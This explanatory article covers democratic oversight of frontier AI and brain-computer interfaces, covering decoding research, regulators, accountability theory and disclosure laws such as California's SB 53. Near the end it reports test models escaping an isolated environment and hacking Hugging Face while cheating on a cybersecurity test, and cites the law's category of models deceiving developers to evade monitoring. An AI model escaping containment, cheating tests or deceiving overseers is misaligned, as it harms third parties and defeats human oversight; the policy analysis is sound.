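# Democratic oversight and accountability for advanced AI and brain-computer interfaces

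## Advanced AI, brain-computer interfaces and their present overseers

Democratic oversight of advanced AI and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) consists of the arrangements that let people who live with these technologies learn what the makers are doing, challenge it, and stop it if necessary. A BCI is an implanted or worn device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or data. The two technologies developed in different industries and are mostly overseen by different authorities. They are linked partly because a few companies and states build the most capable systems of both kinds, and partly because the software that decodes brain signals is itself AI.

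### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The same model writes software, summarises contracts and answers medical questions, which makes it hard to assign to any one existing regulator. A company makes one by training a very large neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) to predict text and other data, correcting the numbers after each error. It then trains the model further on tasks that reward good answers. Several US laws set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many.

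Few companies can pay for computing on this scale. The best-known companies that train such models, called frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI compete with them from China.

Most people first met these models as chatbots, but developers now also run them as agents. An agent is a model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. This can go on for hours, with many copies working at once. Overseers therefore have to watch what the model does as well as what it writes, because an agent may do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone has the chance to reject its output as they could a chatbot's bad answer.

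### How a brain-computer interface works

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a man known as T15 used an implanted BCI at home for nearly two years. He is paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, and strangers cannot understand his speech.

The first step is to sense brain activity. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of a man's motor cortex that controls the muscles used for speech. When he tries to talk, neurons there still fire, and the electrodes detect their electrical activity.

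Machine learning then decodes the signals. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each English sound from the latest signals, and a language model searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sentence. The network learned to recognize the sounds from recordings of attempted speech whose text the researchers already knew. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that a Mandarin decoder got 61.5% of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1% with a language model, so part of the text on the screen is a guess based on what is likely in the language.

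The third step is output. T15's words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness can read them aloud. Other decoders let him move a cursor and click.

Some devices add a fourth step, stimulation, and closed-loop devices adjust it in response to the brain activity they read. In adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, for example, an electrode tracks a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that accompanies the symptoms, and a controller raises or lowers the current accordingly. These adjustments happen in real time, too fast for a clinician to approve each one.

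T15's results are impressive, but the word accuracy above 99% and the average of 56 words a minute that Card and colleagues report come from different conditions. He reached 99% when repeating sentences from a screen aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words a minute. In his own conversations, he marked 53% of sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists faster speeds for earlier speech implants, 62 and 78 words a minute, against about 160 for natural conversation. The advance is that he used the device for more than 3,800 hours, with no researcher in the room, and kept a full-time job.

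### Implants, headsets and who uses them

The main physical difference between BCIs is how far the sensors sit from the neurons. T15's electrodes penetrate the cortex, as do the flexible threads of Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, has eight sensors that rest on the dura, the brain's outer covering. A consumer headset stays outside the skull, so it requires no surgery and anyone can buy one. It usually relies on electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp after bone and skin have weakened and blurred them.

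Very few people have an implant of the kind T15 uses. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. It announced then that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that can support a request to sell a device. Permission for the trial does not mean the FDA has approved the implant, which remains experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

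China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approved the NEO implant for sale on 13 March 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai performed the first commercial implantation in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). NEO detects a paralysed person's attempt to grasp and drives an air-powered glove that closes the hand. By early November, 12 patients had received it commercially, in addition to 32 in the main trial. Yicai's *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (2026), a Shanghai news report, adds that 81.3% of trial participants had a clinically meaningful improvement in bare-handed grasp after a year. That figure compares participants with their own starting point. The patient Yicai profiles trains with the device for about an hour and a half a day and then practises without the glove, so the figure cannot separate the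 implant's effect from that of the exercise.

Neuralink and NEO together therefore account for roughly 75 people. Popular chatbots count their users in the hundreds of millions.

Headset wearers are harder to count because no trial register lists them. In China, about 20 companies sell wearable BCIs, from sleep aids to brain-controlled games, according to Hindustan Times' *China wants to get inside your head*. Some of these devices read brain waves, and others send weak currents into the head. Andrew (2025), in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*, describes EEG headsets sold for meditation, focus and "brain training", but calls these uses claims.

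### What decoders can and cannot read

It is harder to establish whether an implant that picks up attempted speech also picks up speech that the person means to keep private. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, with four participants, including T15, who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Silently imagined words produced a weaker version of the same pattern as attempted words. When participants deliberately imagined whole sentences, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong, which is poor for conversation but far better than chance.

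Those participants were cooperating, so the team also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One woman memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Activity in her speech area encoded the sequence while she held it in mind, but it contained no usable information when she had only one arrow to remember or had to copy a drawn line. She was probably saying "up, right, up" to herself. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

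Decoding worked much less well on free thought. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when participants cleared their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences, though they add that better recording technology might change this.

A decoder that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay in favour of clinical BCIs, makes the common and reassuring argument that a decoder reading only the motor cortex intercepts commands to the muscles and leaves private thoughts "untouched". On this evidence, that claim is too strong, at least for thoughts a person puts into words.

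Brain-computer interfaces can be designed to guard against decoding inner speech that the user means to keep private. Researchers trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but had not yet been tried live. They also built a lock that opens the decoder only when the user thinks of a keyword. In one participant, the lock responded correctly 98.75% of the time.

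Decoding results are weaker and easier to misread when the brain is recorded from outside the skull. Most of the best ones use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, typically with a large machine in a shielded room. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites an earlier result on matching brain recordings to audio, in which the right answer was among the top ten guesses up to 70.7% of the time with MEG and 25.7% with EEG, the signal a headset records. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) has since reported 64% on a different test, in which the computer ranks candidate words and succeeds if the right one is in its top ten.

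Ranking words is far from transcribing thoughts. In this line of research, people typically listen to an audiobook or read, and the decoder is given the time at which each word arrived. Even then, it can use clues other than brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) examined a popular method that decodes neighbouring words together and seemed to raise accuracy from 9.5% to 22.3%. To test whether the method was using brain activity, the study compared the recordings with artificial signals unrelated to any brain. It also found that the overlapping recording windows reveal how long each word lasted, which helps identify the word without any information from the brain. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), warns for similar reasons against pooling scores across tasks, since picking a word from a list,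 recovering the gist and transcribing exactly are different achievements, even though all three produce text.

As of 2026, brain implants can decode attempted speech well and deliberate inner speech roughly, and they sometimes pick up fragments of spontaneous inner speech. No one has demonstrated a consumer headset that can decode a wearer's sentences.

### Where the two technologies meet

AI and brain-computer interfaces overlap most obviously in decoding. T15's latest decoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Systems like his, which combine AI with devices that read or influence the brain, are called neuro-AI.

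BCIs also supply data to AI, because decoders need neurodata, meaning recordings of brain or nerve activity and anything inferred from them. T15's system keeps retraining on his signals as he uses it, though he can switch on a privacy mode that stops the recording. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* anticipates models that learn from many patients' pooled recordings and then need only minutes of adjustment for a new patient. That gives companies and states a reason to collect neurodata. In December 2026 a national BCI data centre launched in Shanghai to gather clinical and research recordings for purposes that include AI training. City News Service's *Shanghai Conference Showcases Latest Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (2026) mentions the centre's privacy protections but does not describe them. Global Times' *China releases world’s first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical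 device standard* reports that the NMPA has also issued a standard, effective September 2027, for the EEG datasets used in AI-based BCI devices.

### Who oversees what

As of December 2026 the main overseers are these:

| | Frontier models | Brain implants | Consumer headsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | State authorities in California, New York and Illinois, under transparency and incident-reporting laws | FDA, before human trials and again before sale | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, for deceptive claims and misuse of data; FDA if the maker claims a medical use |
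| **European Union** | European Commission, through its AI Office, under the AI Act | National authorities for trials; notified bodies (certifiers that governments appoint) before sale | National product-safety and data-protection authorities; device rules also cover headsets that stimulate the brain |
| **United Kingdom** | No dedicated regulator; the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for trials and market surveillance; approved bodies certify before sale | Product-safety authorities and the Information Commissioner; MHRA if the maker claims a medical use |
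| **China** | Cyberspace Administration, which assesses and registers AI services before they open to the public | NMPA, before sale | Market regulator and Cyberspace Administration; NMPA if the maker claims a medical use |

The main difference is between the first two columns. In all four places, a company needs permission before it sells a brain implant, and usually before it tests one on people. Neuralink could not begin its British trial until the MHRA approved it in July 2025 (Tesla Mag, *Neuralink*, 2026). *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* (Hethcoat, 2026) lists preclinical studies, an FDA exemption to experiment and clinical trials as steps that come before any launch in the United States. Neuralink got its first permission for human trials in 2023 and still has no product it is allowed to sell.

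Frontier developers in the United States, the EU and Britain generally decide for themselves when a model is ready to release. The three US state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys, for instance, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. China is a partial exception. Its registration rule can block a release, but it applies only to services for the public, and much of the assessment concerns the content they produce.

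The difference in strictness is better explained by the kind of harm device law grew up around than by the number of people exposed. Device law developed around cases where a surgeon opens a skull and a faulty product injures an identifiable patient. The strict regime covers some dozens of patients, while the looser one covers a large part of humanity. Headsets fit this explanation. A prescription headset for brain stimulation at home needed FDA approval, which it received in December 2025, because its maker sells it to treat depression. A headset that records brain waves to help its owner concentrate can usually go on sale in the United States without such a review, even though it collects neurodata.

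*China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) notes that the FDA and the NMPA both review whether a device is safe and effective for its medical purpose, but that even these strict reviews don't settle who controls the recordings afterwards or whether they may be used to train other AI systems. In the United States, neurodata from an implant that required FDA permission can therefore be used to train a model that required no permission, subject to whatever privacy law applies in the patient's state.

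## What democratic control and accountability mean

The FDA, the European Commission and China's Cyberspace Administration all oversee companies that make AI models or brain implants, but the public has a different relationship with each. Whether people control a technology therefore depends on what its maker owes the authority and what people can do if the authority does its job badly, as well as on whether an authority supervises it at all.

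### Accountability as a relationship

Almost everyone favours accountability, partly because the word can mean openness, fairness, efficiency or good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition, a relationship in which an actor must answer to a forum for its conduct. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal.

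An accountability relationship has three stages. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor, and may dispute the facts or the justification. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records. The developer has to tell a regulator what happened and why. The regulator can demand the logs and dispute the explanation, and can then fine the developer or order a change.

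Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the third stage, the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences need not be legal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still secure redress, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to act on it, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum does not have to use its power every time, as long as the actor knows that it could.

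Bovens wrote about public officials, and one part of his analysis applies differently to companies. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants and agencies. Each answers to whoever delegated that power, and representatives answer to voters at elections. A frontier developer is outside this chain because no voter or minister delegated its power to it. The public can hold it to account only through a forum within the chain, such as a regulator or a legislature.

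Accountability is democratic if the public can replace or correct the forum. Voters can replace it by removing the government that appoints it, and their representatives can correct it by rewriting its mandate or overturning its decision. Democratic control is broader, since it also covers authorising a power in the first place.

### Human oversight, regulation and "democratising AI"

Laws and company policies often promise human oversight, which is different from democratic control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as assigned people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. In the paper's example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects its mistake about one patient, a designer watches for declining accuracy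 over many patients, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. All three may do their jobs perfectly while nobody outside the hospital and its suppliers has any say over whether to use the software.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of delegating if she had to approve each reply, so they propose that she set rules in advance, specify when the agent must ask her, and inspect the results afterwards. This gives control to the agent's user, whose priorities the rules express, but gives her correspondents no part in it.

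Accountability is also possible without human oversight of each action. For example, a legislature can hold the maker of a closed-loop brain stimulator to account even though no clinician could approve each adjustment of the current. Gaube and colleagues also warn about overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A law that required only human oversight could let a company blame an employee without having to answer to an outside forum.

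Regulation is broader than accountability. Governments can steer companies with bans, subsidies and technical rules, none of which requires a company to explain itself. Regulation can also be strict without being democratic. China's Cyberspace Administration can block a chatbot's public release, so developers answer to it, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government it belongs to. Public consultation also differs from accountability, because it collects opinions before a decision. A citizens' jury that advises a company has no power to judge what the company later does.

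Technology companies often say that they are "democratising AI", and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings behind the phrase:

- **Use:** more people can use AI, for instance through a cheap or simple product.
- **Development:** more people can help build it. Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a substantial share of the world's economic output, such as 1%.
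- **Governance:** more people influence decisions about how to use, develop and share AI.

These aims can conflict. Software that discovers drugs can also discover poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research need it. If the public wants it restricted, governing it democratically means letting fewer people use it. Seger and colleagues give governance priority for this reason, since wider access is good only if it serves the people who will live with the results. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* likewise treats a fair and equal procedure for collective decisions as the core of democracy, which access alone cannot provide. Similarly, selling cheap EEG headsets in every shop would spread the use of neurotechnology without giving buyers any say over the rules for their recordings.

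### Do the makers have power over people?

The case for public control has three premises:

1. Advanced AI systems and BCIs give some people power over others.
2. Power over people needs their authorisation and must be open to challenge.
3. Market choice and company promises supply neither.

If all three conditions hold, public institutions have to do the job. Much of the philosophical groundwork comes from *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), a lecture on the software through which people communicate, trade and search. Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. A company has power over prospects when it can ruin a business by changing a search ranking, and power over options when it can remove a function from a platform.

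Lazar applies this to language models, arguing that safety training really governs users, though companies present it as a way to govern the model. When a developer trains a model to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb, it prevents all its users from getting them from the model. That is plainly desirable, but the developer also decides many less obvious cases. Some decisions fall to the model itself. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its Claude models, since replaced, drew on sources ranging from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to Apple's terms of service and did not rank them, so the model had to settle conflicts between them.

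Implant makers have a narrower and more intimate power. Whoever writes the software for a speech implant like T15's influences which sentences it produces, and a bad update could take away the user's voice. At present this power affects a few dozen people, who can turn to doctors and device regulators. The case for strong pat rights is therefore clearer than the case for control by the general public, at least until makers pool neurodata or sell devices that affect many more people.

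Himmelreich (2022) argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that the call to democratise AI rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a demand for legitimation. The objection has some merit, since people expect a state to justify itself because it can tax and imprison them, whereas a software company sells a product. A carmaker that limits the speed of its cars also removes an option, but people don't expect it to get democratic approval first.

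Lazar uses a thought experiment called Pre-Emptopolis to challenge the view that only coercion raises questions of authority. Pre-Emptopolis is a virtual world where most people spend most of their time. Its designers have made forbidden acts impossible, so nobody can steal or hit anyone, and software blocks any message that breaks the designers' rules. Law and punishment have no role there because nobody can disobey. People would still want to know what gave the designers the right to choose the rules, so power can need justifying even when it isn't coercive.

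The first premise is most convincing where people cannot avoid a system that affects something important. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes COMPAS, proprietary software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and informs sentencing and parole in some US courts. Defendants don't choose the software and cannot inspect how it makes its predictions. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that it was opaque but still rejected a challenge to its use. The thought experiment doesn't show that every product restriction is a form of government. A chatbot that declines to write a rude limerick is a much weaker case, since the user can write one or try another chatbot.

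### Authorisation, challenge and expertise

Lazar holds that using power well is not enough to justify a company's having it. A justification must also cover what the power is for and who has the right to hold it. If nobody can constrain a developer, its users could face bad rules later even if its current rules are good. They also rank below it in a hierarchy and have no say in the terms on which they live. Except in rare emergencies, in Lazar's view, authority to govern must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

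*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different idea of legitimacy. Abiri, a legal scholar, considers power legitimate when the people under it widely believe that its holder exercises it rightfully. Social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak and still lost public trust, because users questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri's account explains this backlash well but supports the second premise only weakly. A company could be so well liked that people accepted its rule without any procedure for authorising it. The argument for public control needs Lazar's standard because that company would still lack authority under it, despite being legitimate by Abiri's sociological measure.

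Power also needs to be open to challenge for a more practical reason. Companies and regulators both say they act in the public interest, but *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that the term has no universal definition. Someone has to decide what it requires in a given case, and people who disagree need a way to contest the decision.

The rest of Himmelreich's critique concerns how the public should exercise its authority. Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Such participation, Himmelreich argues, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic.

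These are good reasons not to put every design choice to a public meeting. Seger and colleagues, who favour democratic governance, acknowledge that participatory exercises usually draw self-selected people, who have only a weak claim to speak for everyone. But the second premise does not require mass participation. It is compatible with specialised agencies that answer to elected representatives, and Himmelreich recommends something close to this. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first glance but misconceived. They also grant that democratisation may have drawbacks, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

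A deeper challenge to democratic control is the argument that experts should decide, which Ter-Minassian (2025) sets out in *Democratizing AI Governance* before defending a mixed approach. On this view, a vote cannot establish a scientific truth, and giving everyone an equal voice conflicts with science's need to give more weight to those who know more. The public may also mistake ordinary scientific uncertainty for ignorance, and AI develops faster than legislatures deliberate. The example given is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments put epidemiologists' expertise ahead of public opinion in imposing lockdowns.

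The argument is right about facts. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a matter for testing. But knowing how neural networks work doesn't settle how much of that risk to accept in return for better medical research. In a piece for Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann argues that good collective decisions about AI need other kinds of expertise besides technical expertise, and that companies can make political choices look purely technical.

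The lockdown example is also weaker than it first appears, because in democracies epidemiologists advised, elected governments decided, and voters could judge those governments afterwards. Experts had great influence, but they worked within the chain of delegation and did not replace it. Delegation also partly answers the worry about speed, since an agency can act quickly under a mandate that a legislature took time to write. It helps less when harms are irreversible or when regulators lack the expertise to keep up.

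### Company promises and consumer consent

Some companies have built institutions that resemble public ones. Facebook, now Meta, created an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes the reasons for its rulings. Lazar considers the board's procedures impeccable and many of its decisions reasonable, but argues that it lacks authority to govern because it exists only by the company's unilateral decision. Abiri similarly argues that such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's power to moderate.

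The same problem affects the rules that developers write for their models. Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that a company that drafts a constitution for its AI is asking the public to trust it with political choices. Asking the public for advice does not fully solve this, because the company can still decide which advice to take. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that public participation exercises run by private actors cannot replace democratic politics, and warns that companies may use them to claim legitimacy.

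One view is that consumers' choices already authorise the company, and that the threat of losing customers restrains it. On this view, nobody has to use these products. People accept the terms because they want the service, and they can leave if the company behaves badly.

Lazar concedes much of this. People gain too much from such systems to give them up, and choosing to use them is nothing like selling oneself into slavery. But agreeing to use a service today gives only weak permission for whatever its owner does with it later. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could change what Facebook's news feed promoted for an enormous number of people who had signed up when it worked differently.

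Leaving is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but customers who threaten to leave generally cannot compel a company to explain itself. Leaving also works least well for the people who depend most on a product. Someone who joins an implant trial consents much more carefully than someone who clicks through a website's terms, but if T15 came to distrust his implant's maker, his alternative would be speech that strangers cannot understand. Consent also does not protect people who never used the product. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI, for example, has no subscription with the AI company to cancel.

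### Which public?

Even if all three premises hold, they do not settle who "the people" are. A developer in California can release a model that people use in Nairobi the same day, and Kenyans have no vote in California. Philosophers call the question of who belongs to the public the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote.

There are two plausible ways to define who should have a say. Lazar refers to the community subject to the power, which would include a Kenyan who uses the model and has to follow its rules. Seger and colleagues refer to the people whom a decision affects, which would also include a Kenyan translator who has never used the model but loses work to it. Taken literally, the second definition would give almost everyone on Earth a say in almost every major release. The first is more manageable but leaves out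 some of the people with the most to lose.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses how the affected public could have a say through open consultation or representatives. No global parliament exists to represent them, and Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions can decide only matters within their own borders. They suggest assemblies of people chosen by lot from an affected region or the whole world. These could make recommendations across borders, but someone with legal power would still have to carry them out.

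*To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues that who participates should depend on the decision and its context. That helps with local decisions. A hospital's patients and staff are a natural public for a decision about its diagnostic software, and a country can set conditions for implants that surgeons place within its borders. Each country can also decide which AI services may operate in its market, although a small market has less influence over a developer than the EU does. It is harder to settle who should participate in a decision to train a more dangerous model, because every country might bear the risk while only the developer's home government can easily prevent the training. Democratic theory offers no accepted solution, and public control of frontier AI will remain incomplete for people outside the few countries that host the developers.

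### Three test cases

A developer might release all its test results, incident logs and internal debates in a country where no authority can act on them. This meets Bovens's first stage, information, and journalists may supply some of the second, questioning. The third, consequences, is missing unless publicity does real damage. Bovens accepts informal consequences, so a company that feared for its reputation might be weakly accountable to its critics. But if customers stay and investors don't care, the company is transparent but unaccountable. It could also stop publishing whenever the news became embarrassing. A future regulator could still use what it had disclosed.

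Suppose a regulator can inspect any model and shut it down, but its members serve for life, appoint their successors and control their own budget. Companies are fully accountable to the regulator, but however wise its decisions are, the public is not in control because it can neither replace nor correct the regulator.

An agency can be independent and still be under democratic control. A legislature may sensibly prevent ministers from interfering in individual cases while keeping the power to change the agency's mandate and leadership. Real institutions fall somewhere between full democratic control and none. Bovens observed that courts, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office increasingly monitored the EU's independent agencies, which helped prevent abuses of power, but that the agencies' links to elected bodies remained very indirect. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against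 frontier developers, is more directly accountable to an elected body. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign with two-thirds of the votes cast, if these represent a majority of its members. However, this is a very blunt way to correct a mistaken decision about one model.

A BCI user may consent to data use that affects other people. Suppose a patient with a speech implant understands what the maker plans to do with the recordings and freely agrees. The maker pools them with other patients' data to train a better decoder, which benefits future patients. The maker later adapts the software for headsets that employers use to monitor workers' attention.

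The patient's consent authorises the maker to use the patient's own recordings, but not to exercise power over the workers, who were never asked. The maker is accountable to the patient if the patient can demand an explanation and withdraw, but withdrawal may come too late to undo what the decoder has learned, and the workers still have no forum of their own. The public's legitimate concern is with what the maker may build from the data and where others may use it. A legislature can limit both without letting strangers veto a patient's choice to donate data, which could help many people speak.

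## What developers must disclose

Regulators and parliaments cannot question a company about something they have never heard of. Developers of frontier models run most of the tests, keep the logs and decide who sees them. The first stage of accountability, informing the forum, therefore depends heavily on what the law requires developers to disclose.

Disclosure could lead to correction quickly if outsiders find a fault in what a company has published, such as a missing test, and press the company or alert the authorities. It could also do so more slowly, through legislation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. If companies have to produce evidence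 about risks, lawmakers can begin with disclosure and add stricter rules once they know more.

Under "trust but verify", the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives companies' filings. The report is an insiders' account, though it openly describes what the law still lacks.

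### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but does not need a safety framework.

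Nearly all the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is narrowly defined. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A hiring tool that rejected thousands of applicants because of their race would not meet this definition.

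A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does next, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

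The company must also publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day of release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company can include this in a system card, the technical document developers commonly issue with a model.

This public report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. Developers often use their strongest models internally first, so the law imposes a separate duty for internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, the company must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries.

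Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
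- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can report incidents too, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law also protects some employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek fines.

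### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general pattern. In the EU, developers can voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments broadly agree on how to regulate frontier models but differ on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

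| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Statute, in force since January 2026 | Statute, in force from January 2027 | Statute, enacted in 2026 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding |
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | The most powerful models | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
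| **Safety framework** | Published in full, apart from redactions | Published, apart from redactions | Required | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed to reduce risk |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Recipient** | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State authorities | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

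Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory sends the AI Office a detailed report on a model before release, but the public may get only a summary. The code's incident rules cover more than California's. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt, and two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so it is open to dispute whether the rules cover laboratory accidents. When the code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

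### What companies have revealed so far

The published frameworks are the most visible product of SB 53, although the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, according to the law's preamble. The law made it an offence for companies to break their frameworks and set a deadline for explaining changes to them.

The confidential filings are harder to assess. Cal OES must deliver its first annual summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The law requires the agency to anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

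The law did not require the most important disclosure of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and SB 53 has no category for a model that only breaks into another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that those did not trigger the law either.

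This is a serious failure for a law whose purpose is to generate evidence. Lawmakers need early warnings, such as a model escaping and attacking a stranger's servers without killing anyone, but SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury. The Carnegie report still describes the law as a critical first step. It concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen its system for evaluating models, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

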